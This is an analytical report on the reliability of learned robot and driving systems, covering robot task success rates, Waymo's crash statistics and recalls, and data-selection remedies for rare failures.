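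Figure, which builds humanoid robots, measured directly how data affects success. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, the company trained two models that differed only in whether their training included a large dataset of human behaviour. It then tested them in 30 unfamiliar homes, where the robots had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. The robots completed the whole task in 56% of trials with the human data and 9% without it.

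That is a big improvement in usefulness but a small one in reliability. The failure rate fell from 91% to 44%, about a third of a nine. Dyna Robotics (2026) claims that pretraining on human video raised success on precise manufacturing tasks from 20% to between 80% and 90%. This larger gain cut failures by a factor of four to eight, still less than one nine. Both results come from the companies' own tests.

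### Training on the robot's own attempts

A demonstration teaches a robot how to do a task, but it may not cover the mistakes the robot tends to make. Physical Intelligence, another developer of robot models, also trains on those mistakes, using a method called Recap. The robot attempts the task, people correct it when it goes wrong, and training then favours the actions that worked better than expected. The corrections serve the same purpose as DAgger for driving models, because they start from positions the robot reached by itself.

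Amin and colleagues (2026) report that on some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The trained model could make espresso for an entire day. Halving the failure rate adds 0.3 of a nine of reliability, so going from 10% failures to 0.1% would take nearly seven halvings. Each halving would also leave fewer failures to learn from. This is Liu and Feng's curse of rarity, but milder because robots can practise all day.

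This kind of practice doesn't always require a separate model for each task. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes one general model that performs as well as the company's specialised ones. The model can also transfer skills to a different robot, though less reliably. It folded T-shirts with 80% success on an industrial robot for which the company had collected no folding data, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*.

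Generalist's *GEN-1* (2026) reports the most striking gain, with success rates for three tasks. Each model received extra training on the task itself, which for GEN-1 took about an hour of robot data.

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

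The average failure rate fell from 36% to 1% in five months, an improvement of about 1.6 nines. More data can't plausibly explain all of this improvement. The pretraining dataset roughly doubled, from 270,000 hours to just over half a million. If failures followed a power law in data alone, the exponent would have to be nearly 6, about seven times the highest that Lin and colleagues measured.

Generalist also credits other changes, including more compute, better algorithms, reinforcement learning and new ways of running the model. The result is good evidence that reliability on selected tasks can improve quickly, but so much changed at once that it does little to support a scaling law in data. The company acknowledges that some tasks it tried did not reach 99%, and that some jobs would need an even higher rate.

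### How failures add up over a long task

A success rate of 99% per step is not enough for a long task. If a task has n steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and one failure ruins the whole task, the robot finishes with probability p^n. At 99% per step, it finishes a 50-step task about 61% of the time (0.99^50). To finish that task 99% of the time, it needs a success rate of about 99.98% per step, which means cutting its failures per step by a factor of about 50.

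Some weak results look better under the same formula. If a household chore took 50 independent steps, Figure's 56% success rate would correspond to 98.8% per step. Longer tasks have lower success rates even if the robot handles each object equally well.

Retrying changes the calculation. Suppose a step fails with probability q, and the robot notices and can undo a share c of its failed steps. It then tries each of those once more, with the same chance of success. The failure rate per step becomes

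q(1 − c) + cq²

The first term is for failures that the robot misses or can't undo, and the second is for retries that fail again. With q at 1%, a 50-step task works out as follows:

| Share of failed steps noticed and undone | Chance of finishing all 50 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| 50% | 78% |
| 90% | 95% |
| 99% | 99% |
| All | 99.5% |

A robot that catches nearly all its mistakes can therefore finish long tasks reliably without improving at individual steps. Retrying can also double the scaling exponent. If the robot catches every failure, only the q² term remains, so when q falls with data as a power law with exponent α, the failure rate after retrying falls with exponent 2α. With α at 0.5, each additional nine of reliability would take 10 times the data instead of 100. But if the robot misses even a small share of its failures, those make up most of the remaining failures once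 q is low enough, and the exponent returns to α.

Retries also help less when the cause of the first failure is still present. A gripper that can't hold a slippery bottle will probably drop it again. If the robot detects every failure but only half of its retries work, it finishes the 50-step task 78% of the time instead of 99.5%.

Generalist says that if a washer slips while GEN-1 is sorting car parts, the robot may put the washer down and pick it up again, or adjust it with its other hand. The company says these behaviours lie well outside the training data, but it gives no figure for how often they work. It also warns that improvised actions can be a liability when they aren't what the user wanted.

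### What 20 successes in 20 attempts prove

Robot tests take time, so many include only a small number of attempts. A perfect score in 20 attempts can't rule out a failure rate of up to about 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. A robot that fails 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 20, because 0.86^20 is about 0.05.

The uncertainty in a robot's measured success rate shrinks slowly as the number of test attempts grows. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* gives the example of a robot that succeeds in 90% of 70 attempts. Its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80.5% to 95.9%. Narrowing that range to about two percentage points on either side takes 1,030 attempts.

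Small tests can be enough to compare two versions of a system. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes an experiment in which robot arms controlled by a version of OpenAI's language model Astra had to stand three bottles upright. They succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the original control software and in 10 of 10 with new software. If the two versions were equally good, a difference this large would occur only about 3% of the time. So the new software is probably better, but its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%.

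These calculations assume that attempts are independent, but attempts in the same room may tend to succeed or fail together. Lin and colleagues tested each model five times in each of only eight rooms. For pouring, the success rate varied between rooms with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. Chance alone would produce about 16, so we can't tell from these results whether some rooms were harder than others. Making one attempt in each of 40 rooms would avoid the problem.

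### The longest runs

Dyna's earlier model, DYNA-1, provides one of the best-documented long runs, though the figures come from the company. Robotics & Automation News (2025) reports that it folded more than 700 napkins in 24 hours without human help, with a success rate above 99.4%. Pierce (2025), in *A Robot Learns How to Fold Napkins*, puts the number at more than 850. A failure rate of 0.6% is 2.2 nines, but it amounts to only four or five bad napkins, so the true failure rate could plausibly be between 0.2% and 1.5%, or 2.8 to 1.8 nines.

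Generalist reports even longer runs without intervention: 1,800 blocks packed, over 200 robot vacuums serviced, 200 boxes folded, over 100 phones packed and 86 T-shirts folded. A robot that succeeds on 99% of items would have about a 13% chance of folding 200 boxes without a failure, so a company could get such a run by filming several attempts. The same robot would have almost no chance of packing 1,800 blocks without a failure, because it would fail about 18 times on average.

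If all 1,800 attempts succeeded and the company didn't pick the run for its length, the failure rate is probably below 0.17%, a reliability of at least 2.8 nines. In that case, packing blocks is much easier than the three tasks in the table. The other possibility is that the robot sometimes failed and carried on without help, which "without intervention" doesn't rule out.

The longest deployment was at a BMW factory, where a Figure robot moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours, according to Market Business News. The robot worked behind additional safety barriers. We can't calculate a failure rate from this total without a count of dropped parts and human interventions. If the robot had failed 1% of the time, it would have mishandled about 900 parts.

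Reliability is lower when the surroundings are new or the tasks are more varied. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026) reports that a research team used a language model to write robot programs, then ran the programs without the model. The programs succeeded in 92.1% of trials across eight tasks. Laurente-Ticong reports that in a simulated test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, the best language model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts at household and industrial tasks.

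| Test | Failure rate | Nines | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding napkins for 24 hours | 0.6% | 2.2 | Robotics & Automation News |
| Three tasks with GEN-1 | 1% | 2.0 | Generalist |
| Eight tasks with pre-written programs | 7.9% | 1.1 | EconoTimes |
| Four tasks in new rooms | 7.5% to 15% | 0.8 to 1.1 | Lin and colleagues |
| Ten tasks with a simulated humanoid | 39% | 0.4 | Laurente-Ticong |
| Household tasks in new homes | 44% | 0.4 | Market Business News |

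The tasks differ in difficulty, so the table can't isolate the effect of new surroundings. Only the simulated humanoid test comes from an organisation that didn't build the system it tested. Customers can provide another check. On Physical Intelligence's website, one customer reports a clear improvement in reliability with each new model, but still has a team of people who step in remotely.

Independent benchmarks confirm that robots are improving quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many benchmarks. On five benchmarks, the best model now reaches an 80% success rate on 43% of tasks, compared with 25% three months earlier and 17% a year before that. But an 80% success rate is only 0.7 nines of reliability, so a robot can pass this threshold on a task long before it does the task reliably. On the hardest real-robot tasks in one benchmark, the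 top language model finished only one in ten.

Rankings also depend on which tasks a benchmark includes. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra briefly ranked first on RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks. Astra did very well on tasks that needed general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest number, but struggled with precise movements. Adding a couple more precision tasks could have put another model first.

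No fixed set of tasks covers everything a robot will encounter at work. Understanding Robots describes a walking robot that could cross almost every surface its developers tried. But it tripped on an unusually rough, high-friction carpet, and the company responded by buying many carpets.

Most of these failures are harmless, which makes them hard to compare with crashes. Dyna's robot spoiled a napkin about every five hours, while a human driver travelling at 30 miles per hour would go about 160,000 hours between serious-injury crashes on Waymo's benchmark. Safety depends on how often a robot injures somebody or breaks something, which a success rate doesn't measure. Artificial Analysis tested for breakage separately by giving nine language models control of a simulated robot and telling them that a dish was fragile. Laurente-Ticong reports that seven of them broke it at least once, including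 the model with the highest overall score.

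## What does the record of driverless cars on the road show?

Driverless taxis have now driven far enough for us to count injuries rather than proxies such as failed simulations. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Over that distance, they had 82% fewer crashes with any injury than Waymo's human benchmark, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death.

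The 95% reduction implies only three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%. Waymo's cars are about 1.3 nines better than human drivers on serious crashes and about 0.75 nines better on injury crashes.

### How Waymo builds its human benchmark

Companies that run automated cars in the US must report their crashes to NHTSA, and Waymo counts its own crashes from those reports. It compares them with a benchmark for human drivers, which is based on police records. Because dense areas have more crashes per mile, Waymo weights each neighbourhood's human crash rate by how much its cars drive there. If a tenth of its driving in a city is in one district, that district's human crash rate gets a tenth of the weight in the city's benchmark.

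The benchmark counts every vehicle in a crash, so a collision between two human drivers adds two to the total. This makes it comparable to Waymo's count, which includes every crash involving one of its cars. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so counting each human collision only once would make people look almost twice as safe as they are.

Besides leaving out freeways, the comparison doesn't adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. None of the cities gets much snow. The human benchmark includes drunk drivers, distracted drivers and people in old cars. A sober, attentive driver would be a tougher standard, but nobody has good mileage data for such drivers.

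The age of the human-driven cars used for comparison seems to matter little. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than for people driving recent cars with modern driver assistance. The reinsurer Swiss Re led the analysis in collaboration with Waymo.

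Waymo's cars also drive some of their miles with nobody on board to be hurt. This probably doesn't explain much of the drop in injuries either, because crashes in which an airbag deploys are also down by 82%, and the airbags work whether or not the car is empty.

Waymo's comparison with human drivers also leaves out crashes that a Waymo helps to cause without being touched, because police data leaves out vehicles that nothing hit. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes one such excluded crash from October 2025. A routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge, though it wasn't qualified for freeways, and it stopped in the right-hand lane. Just over two minutes later, an SUV steering around it hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people complained of back pain.

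### What the insurers' institute found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, did its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), using companies' crash reports from 2021 to 2024. Teoh and colleagues removed duplicates and incidents that weren't crashes, then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each remaining crash to the police.

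According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), only 22% of 736 crashes met that standard. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of them in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

The agreement is reassuring, although both comparisons start from crash reports that Waymo wrote. The 68% also depends on the researchers' judgement of which crashes were reportable. If they had counted 80 instead of 64, the reduction would have been 60%.

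Waymo's crash rate varied by city. It was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. Waymo only began limited operation in Austin in 2024, so the sample there was small. By June 2026 it had driven 21 million miles in the city and reported 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark.

San Francisco's smaller gap is harder to explain. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that it may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable. Waymo (2025) notes that California police records systematically miss crashes that only damage property, which would make human drivers look safer than they are. But Los Angeles has the same state reporting rules and a gap twice as large, so underreporting can be the main reason only if San Francisco's records are much less complete than Los Angeles's.

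### Does the crash rate fall as miles accumulate?

At the end of 2025, when Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles, the reduction in injury crashes was also 82%. But these figures are cumulative averages, so they change slowly. A 90% reduction in the first half of 2026 alone would have raised the total only from 82% to 85%.

Subtracting one release from the next gives a clearer picture. Waymo reported 544 fewer injury crashes than the benchmark to December 2025, a reduction of 81.69%. Human drivers would therefore have had 666 and Waymo had 122. The same calculation for each city, before and after December, gives:

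| City | Injury crashes and miles to December 2025 | Per million miles | Injury crashes and miles, January to June 2026 | Per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 40 in 68.6 million | 0.58 | 12 in 23.5 million | 0.51 |
| San Francisco | 41 in 53.5 million | 0.77 | 14 in 28.9 million | 0.48 |
| Los Angeles | 34 in 37.9 million | 0.90 | 24 in 29.2 million | 0.82 |
| Austin | 7 in 10.7 million | 0.65 | 4 in 10.3 million | 0.39 |
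| All four | 122 in 170.7 million | 0.71 | 54 in 92.0 million | 0.59 |

The table leaves out Atlanta, which the December release didn't include. It also assumes that Waymo didn't later reclassify old crashes.

The rate fell in all four cities, and by 18% overall, but chance could explain the whole difference. The 95% confidence interval was 0.59 to 0.85 for the earlier rate and 0.44 to 0.77 for the later one. Airbag crashes in the same cities rose from 0.28 to 0.33 per million miles, which could also be chance.

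The human benchmark also fell, mostly because of San Francisco. The same subtraction gives about 3.9 injury crashes per million miles up to December and 3.3 afterwards. Unless Waymo changed how it calculates the benchmark, its newer miles were in places where people crash less. Waymo's injury crash rate was 82% below the human benchmark in both periods.

We can use this to put a rough limit on the exponent. If Waymo's injury rate, relative to the human rate, followed a power law in total driverless miles with an exponent of 0.5, the relative rate in the new block would be about 45% of the average up to December. The actual figure is 98%, with a plausible range of 71% to 134%. An exponent of 0.25 would give 71%, the bottom of that range, so the data are consistent with anything from no improvement to an exponent of about 0.25.

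Driverless miles are only a stand-in for what the software learned from, though. Waymo's system had years of supervised and simulated driving before its first driverless mile, so its total experience grew by a smaller factor than its driverless miles did. The exponent could therefore be higher if measured against total experience.

The subtraction gives three serious crashes up to December and none in the first half of 2026, when human drivers would have had about 20. At its earlier rate, Waymo would have had about 1.8 on average, with a 17% chance of none, so the drop to zero isn't evidence of improvement yet. The count may also rise, because Waymo confirms serious injuries from police reports and marks a case as unknown if it can't get the report before publishing.

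### Earlier releases and other data

Earlier figures don't help much, because the methods changed. Waymo says that in October 2024 it began reading each case for injuries of unknown severity and introduced the weighting by neighbourhood. Before that, *Waymo debuts new data hub to showcase its safety* (Gopal, 2024) reported 84% fewer airbag crashes over the first 22 million miles.

EVMagz reports a 79% reduction in airbag crashes over 96 million miles, which implies about 33 crashes. But a worked example on Waymo's page has 34 such crashes in 71.1 million miles. If both figures used the same definitions, there would have been no airbag crashes in the 25 million miles in between, so the definitions probably differ.

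*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an analysis of the first 7.1 million driverless miles that already found a reduction in injury crashes of about 80%. If the methods were comparable, the reduction would have changed by only two percentage points as driverless miles increased 38-fold.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) looked for a trend in incidents per autonomous mile, using incidents from a public database and 23.4 million miles driven in California between December 2020 and November 2024. The rate fell, but not by enough to rule out chance (p = 0.27). The incidents also came from several places, while the miles came only from California, so the trend could have other causes.

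### Harder places, or other people's mistakes?

Waymo's shift toward harder cities could hide only a little progress. Los Angeles has the highest injury rate of the four cities, and its share of the miles rose from 22% to 32%. With the old mix of cities, the new block's rate would have been 0.56 instead of 0.59. Waymo publishes no crash rates for freeways, the hardest part of its recent expansion, so freeways can't explain why the street figures stayed level.

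A floor set by other drivers explains more. For their review, Understanding AI's writers read Waymo's reports on 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or deployed an airbag:

- In 48, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.
- In 12, another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from some other direction.
- In 12, somebody ran into a moving Waymo, for example by turning across its path.
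- In 2, including the fall near the Golden Gate Bridge, nothing hit the Waymo.
- In 4, the responsibility was mixed or unclear.

Only one of the 78 involved a moving Waymo that hit somebody and could plausibly share the blame. That Waymo braked from 17 to 6 mph before striking a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. Most of the other possible mistakes involved stopping in the wrong place or for too long. In Arizona, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, which ran over his foot and then stopped on it for more than eight minutes.

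If Waymo had prevented all six crashes in the last two groups, its injury rate would have fallen by about 8%, from 82% below the rate for human drivers to about 84% below. Even perfect driving might therefore have little effect on the comparison with human drivers. The estimate is rough, partly because the reviewers had to rely on Waymo's own accounts.

The figures by type of crash point the same way. Here the new block includes Atlanta, and the human numbers are what the benchmark would predict for the same driving:

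| Type of injury crash | To December 2025: Waymo, human | January to June 2026: Waymo, human |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle runs into the back of another | 57, 102 | 31, 67 |
| Follows from an earlier crash | 11, 35 | 12, 20 |
| Vehicles collide at an intersection | 10, 262 | 5, 142 |
| Pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | 18, 143 | 6, 58 |
| Single vehicle | 2, 46 | 0, 26 |

Waymo's smallest improvement is in the first row, 48% over both periods together. We would expect a figure close to that from a car that never runs into anybody. Each rear-end collision between two cars adds two vehicles to the benchmark, the striking car and the one it hit. A car that never hit the one in front, but was hit from behind as often as human drivers are, would have half the human rate. Streetsblog USA reports that in the IIHS study, Waymos ran into the backs of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers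 did.

Excluding the first two rows, there were 54 injury crashes involving Waymo cars up to December and 18 afterwards, a drop of about a third relative to the benchmark. This may be the improvement that is hidden in the total, but it could be chance, and I chose the grouping after seeing the numbers.

Better driving can lower the floor, however. Often only one of the two drivers in an intersection collision made the mistake, so eliminating one driver's mistakes might prevent only about half of these crashes. Waymo has 96% fewer of them, so its cars must be avoiding many collisions that somebody else's mistake would otherwise have caused. Gentler braking or better choices about where to stop might also prevent some of the rear-end crashes.

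### Freeway construction zones

Crash rates can stay low while a system repeatedly mishandles a rare situation. Waymo started offering freeway rides to customers in Phoenix at the end of 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's account of what happened next:

- On April 11, 2026, a car drove past a ramp closure sign into a planned construction zone in Phoenix. Five more did the same on April 19.
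- Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put in place operational measures to improve the cars' awareness of closures.
- On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The software had given priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.
- On May 19, Waymo restricted freeway driving again. In June it decided on a recall of 3,871 vehicles, which received new software by June 29.

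Waymo resumed public freeway rides in Phoenix on July 29, according to *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix*. In November, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* (Chen, 2026) reported further recalls for the same kind of failure. By then, California's Department of Motor Vehicles had banned Waymo from the state's freeways.

The first fix dealt with closures that road authorities had planned and announced. It didn't make the cars prioritize cones over other hazards, so a different version of the problem appeared in another region a month later. The second, broader fix improved the cars' recognition of construction zones, made them slow down when they might be in one, and changed the priorities. The failures in November suggest that it didn't cover every case.

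All 13 failures in spring happened on three days. Human drivers make many of their mistakes independently, but Waymo's cars run the same software, so if one car mishandles a closure, the next one to arrive probably will too. This makes a failure easier to reproduce and study, but it also means a single unusual closure can produce several dangerous events in one night.

These events hardly show up in crash data. When Waymo announced the recall, NHTSA's records had only four incidents involving Waymo cars on or near Phoenix freeways, and none was in a construction zone. Waymo argues on its safety page that its low crash rates show its cars can handle many of the challenging situations people face. That is reasonable for hazards that come up every week, such as somebody running a red light, but crash rates are weak evidence about a hazard that is rare and usually ends without a collision.

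### Stopped school buses

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after reports that Waymos were driving past such buses. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the Austin school district documented 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more violations.

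Waymo told NHTSA that it had finished installing a software fix for robotaxis running school bus stop signs on November 17, 2025, and it filed a recall on December 10. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), the agency later found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the National Transportation Safety Board is also investigating.

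The fix may have reduced the failure rate even though most of the incidents came after it. Waymo drove more than half as many miles in the first half of 2026 as in its entire history before that, so the rate could have halved and most of the incidents could still have come later. To measure the change, we would need the number of incidents, which NHTSA hasn't published, and the number of times a Waymo met a stopped school bus. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, but a citation requires somebody to record the violation and pursue it.

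Still, the failure was common enough to matter. Waymo's 19 school-bus violations in Austin exceed the 11 injury crashes it had there in all its driving up to June 2026. A violation can occur without a collision, so avoiding every school-bus violation might not have changed the crash statistics.

People can also contribute to these failures. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* describes a January 2026 case in which a Waymo stopped behind a school bus, then drove on after a remote worker gave it a mistaken answer. HeadTopics is a news aggregator, so this account is weaker evidence than NHTSA's filings. If it is accurate, the car was right to stop, and the worker's answer made things worse.

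### Tesla's record and disengagement counts

A similar analysis isn't possible for Tesla with public data. Understanding AI reports that Tesla's robotaxi service had two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August until the time of its review. But Tesla redacts most of the important details in its reports, and its service was much smaller than Waymo's. IIHS points out that companies don't have to report how many miles they drive or whether a human driver was on board. Waymo is the only company that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage.

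A run with no injury crashes is hard to interpret without knowing the mileage. On Waymo's benchmark for Austin, human drivers have 3.25 injury crashes per million miles. A fleet as safe as the average human would have about a 5% chance of driving 920,000 miles without one. A fleet with Waymo's own crash rate in Austin would have the same chance of driving about 5.7 million miles without one. If Tesla's fleet drove much less than 920,000 miles, its clean record doesn't even show that it is safer than human drivers.

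Some Tesla owners log their trips with the company's supervised driving software and count disengagements, the moments when they take over. These counts can cover many more roads than a robotaxi service does, but the drivers are volunteers who choose their own routes and decide which interventions were critical. Owners who have learned where the software performs badly may take over early or avoid those places, which changes the count even if the software stays the same.

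Disengagement rates also don't measure crash rates. Suppose drivers make one critical intervention every 1,000 miles. Without those interventions, the car would match the human benchmark of one serious-injury crash per 4.8 million miles only if no more than one in 4,800 of them had prevented such a crash. Nobody can observe that fraction, because the driver stepped in before the outcome was known.

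California's disengagement reports have the same weakness, although they come from companies instead of volunteers. They count test drivers' interventions and faults in the automation during testing. A company that tests on difficult streets, or tells its drivers to intervene early, will look worse. The reports also don't measure driverless service, where nobody is behind the wheel to take over. They can help a company track one system on similar routes under a constant intervention policy, but differences between companies in miles per disengagement mostly reflect how they test.

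### What the record says about the learned parts

Waymo's crash rate depends on its learned models, but also on its sensors, routing, remote staff and restrictions on where the cars may drive. Waymo says that remote assistance has helped it expand safely. If the crash rate falls, any of these factors could be responsible.

The construction-zone recall shows how hard it would be to separate the effects of better models from those of operational changes. The remedy included new software, better advance information about planned closures, and more help from remote staff. While the cars were off the freeways, their failure rate in freeway construction zones was zero without any improvement in the models. HeadTopics reports a similar response to flooding. After an empty Waymo drove into a flooded road in San Antonio in April 2026, the company removed high-risk roads from its service area while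 it worked on a technical fix.

The record also can't be used to fit a scaling law, because Waymo doesn't publish the model size, training data or compute behind each software release. Its safety page pools crashes from all releases because, Waymo says, splitting the miles into smaller groups would weaken the statistics. The number of driverless miles can't stand in for the amount of training data, which can come from other driving. The training set in Waymo's published scaling study, for example, came from human safety drivers.

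The record shows that a system with learned parts can reach a very low rate of serious crashes within its operating domain, about one per 90 million miles so far. Nobody has shown that a driving model could reach that rate alone. Even if the model's failure rate falls slowly as data grows, the whole system can improve faster, because engineers can add a remote helper or close a road to the cars much faster than they can collect 100 times as much data. But each of these measures covers only the situations somebody thought of, and Waymo's cars kept entering closed lanes after two rounds of them.

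## What reduces rare failures faster than adding ordinary data?

More ordinary driving data mostly gives a model more of the situations it already handles. Developers can instead change what the model trains on, add a second system alongside it, or keep the car away from situations it can't handle. Few of these remedies have published measurements, and most of those measurements are at failure rates far higher than is acceptable on public roads.

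### Collecting more of what the model gets wrong

The most direct remedy is to find situations that the model handles badly and add examples of them. Zheng and colleagues at Li Auto sorted 2 million driving recordings into 23 types of scenario and picked two that the model handled poorly. Judging by their labels, one is a lane change near a side road and the other is a move from a side road onto a highway. The researchers added recordings of both but kept the total amount of data the same, so the improvement had to come from the changed mix of scenarios.

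By their account, doubling the examples cut open-loop error by 9.7% in one scenario and 16.9% in the other, and quadrupling them cut it by 32.9% and 22.8%. Taken at face value, those figures imply exponents between 0.15 and 0.29. The increases weren't exact doublings, though, and one was only 45%. The actual counts give a narrower range:

| Scenario | Recordings | Average distance error | Exponent, relative to the first row |
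|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change near a side road | 4,972 | 0.788 | |
| | 7,218 | 0.711 | 0.28 |
| | 21,836 | 0.529 | 0.27 |
| Side road to highway | 643 | 0.786 | |
| | 1,485 | 0.653 | 0.22 |
| | 2,569 | 0.593 | 0.20 |

These exponents are only a little higher than the 0.188 that Li Auto measured for all its data, so targeted examples don't make the curve much steeper. Their advantage is that doubling a scarce class takes few new examples. In the highway scenario, 1,926 extra recordings cut the error by about a quarter. If that error had followed the overall power law instead, the same improvement would have taken about 7 million.

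The saving is in labelling and training, not necessarily in driving. The highway scenario made up about one recording in 3,100, so a car that recorded everything would need about 6 million recordings, or 45,000 hours, to capture another 1,926 examples. A fleet of a million customers' cars, each driving an hour a day, would collect those examples in little more than an hour if software in the cars could recognise the scenario and upload only those clips.

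Even that fleet would take 13 years to collect 643 examples of a scenario that occurs once in a billion recordings, because it would encounter one only about once a week. Developers also have to know what to look for, which is harder when nobody has seen the failure yet.

The experiment measured only open-loop error, and Zheng and colleagues report results for the two chosen scenarios but not for the other 21, whose share of the data shrank. The results therefore don't show whether a car trained this way would crash less often in the two chosen scenarios, or more often elsewhere.

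### Discarding ordinary examples

In data pruning, the developer collects a large dataset, scores each example by how much it is likely to teach the model, and discards the low-scoring ones. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) argues that pruning can make error fall faster than any power law as the pruned dataset grows.

The theory describes a perceptron, a simple classifier that divides its inputs with a flat boundary. A second perceptron, the teacher, supplies the correct labels. Examples are harder the closer they are to the boundary. With randomly chosen data, the error falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples (an exponent of 1), because each new example narrows down the boundary's position less than the one before.

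If the developer always keeps the same share of the data, say the hardest 20%, the error falls exponentially at first but then returns to the old power law. To sustain the exponential decline, the developer has to keep a smaller share each time the original dataset grows. When data is scarce, keeping the easy examples works better because they show roughly where the boundary is.

Sorscher and colleagues found signs of the same faster-than-power-law decline in image classifiers trained on three standard datasets. But when they tested ten scoring methods on ImageNet, the largest of these datasets, most did poorly. The best ones needed a lot of computing power and a label for every image, so they developed a method that needs less computing power and no labels, and it performed about as well.

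The later *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that pruning by score can't beat the power law because it generally fails when it keeps 30% of the data or less. The paper reports a large drop in performance in that range. This is a serious objection to the exponential result, which depends on keeping an ever smaller share of the data.

Hutter's memorising learner gives an estimate of what ideal selection could achieve for rare situations. If the developer trains on exactly one example of each situation, starting with the most common, the learner has memorised n situations after n examples, instead of roughly n^(1/β). Its failure rate then falls with an exponent of β − 1 instead of (β − 1)/β. With β at 2, the exponent doubles from 0.5 to 1. The gain is smaller when the tail is heavier. With β at 1.25, the exponent rises only from 0.2 to 0.25, and cutting the failure rate tenfold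 still takes 10,000 times as many examples.

Both calculations count only the examples the model trains on and leave out the work of collecting the pool they come from. It is also hard to choose a pruning rule for driving data. A dataset can have too many recordings of lane keeping and hardly any of fallen motorcyclists, so the advice for abundant data applies to some parts of it and the advice for scarce data to others. A score based on the model's error would also tend to keep ambiguous scenes, such as those where the car could pass an obstacle on either side, however many of them the model has seen.

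### Scenario boosting

Mobileye's remedy combines targeted data with an automatic search for failures. In their post on scenario boosting, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua start from boosting, an older technique that repeatedly finds the examples a model gets wrong and gives them more weight. Boosting is flawed for driving because it can give a single mislabelled example more and more weight, and because it can only reuse examples already in the training set.

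Their method gives weight to kinds of situation instead of single examples. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all driving. Scenario boosting looks for the model θ that solves

min over θ of [ max over s of E(loss of θ on variations of s) ]

Here s is a scenario that someone could describe in words, such as a motorcycle rider lying in the road and facing oncoming traffic. E is the average over many variations of that scenario. The maximum selects the scenario with the worst average, and the model is then trained to do better on it.

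Suppose a model always fails in a scenario that occurs with a probability of one in ten million. This adds only 0.00001% to its average failure rate, so ordinary training does little to fix it. The new objective scores each scenario by its own failure rate, averaged over variations of that scenario, so this one scores 100% and gets top priority. A single bad label has little effect on that average, so it doesn't get the same priority.

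An AI agent called Meteor does the searching, in a loop:

1. It examines a failure and proposes a cause. In one example, it suggests that the model overlooks pedestrians unless it can see a head, torso and legs.
2. It writes database searches that should find more such cases, such as "torso visible, no legs" or "feet hidden by car hood".
3. It runs the current model on the results. If the loss is clearly worse than average, Meteor accepts the explanation.
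4. The model trains on these examples, and the search starts again.

When there are too few real recordings of a failure, synthetic scenes can provide more examples. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes Genario, a tool that recreates a failure as a photorealistic synthetic scene and then varies the obstacle, light and weather. It can turn one recording of debris on a dry road into many scenes with rain, snow, glare or darkness.

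The posts show examples of what the tools find and generate, but neither gives failure rates before and after training. The closest evidence for the training step is Li Auto's experiment, which supports an exponent of only 0.2 to 0.3. People chose the scenarios in that experiment, and there is no comparable evidence that an agent can find the ones that matter.

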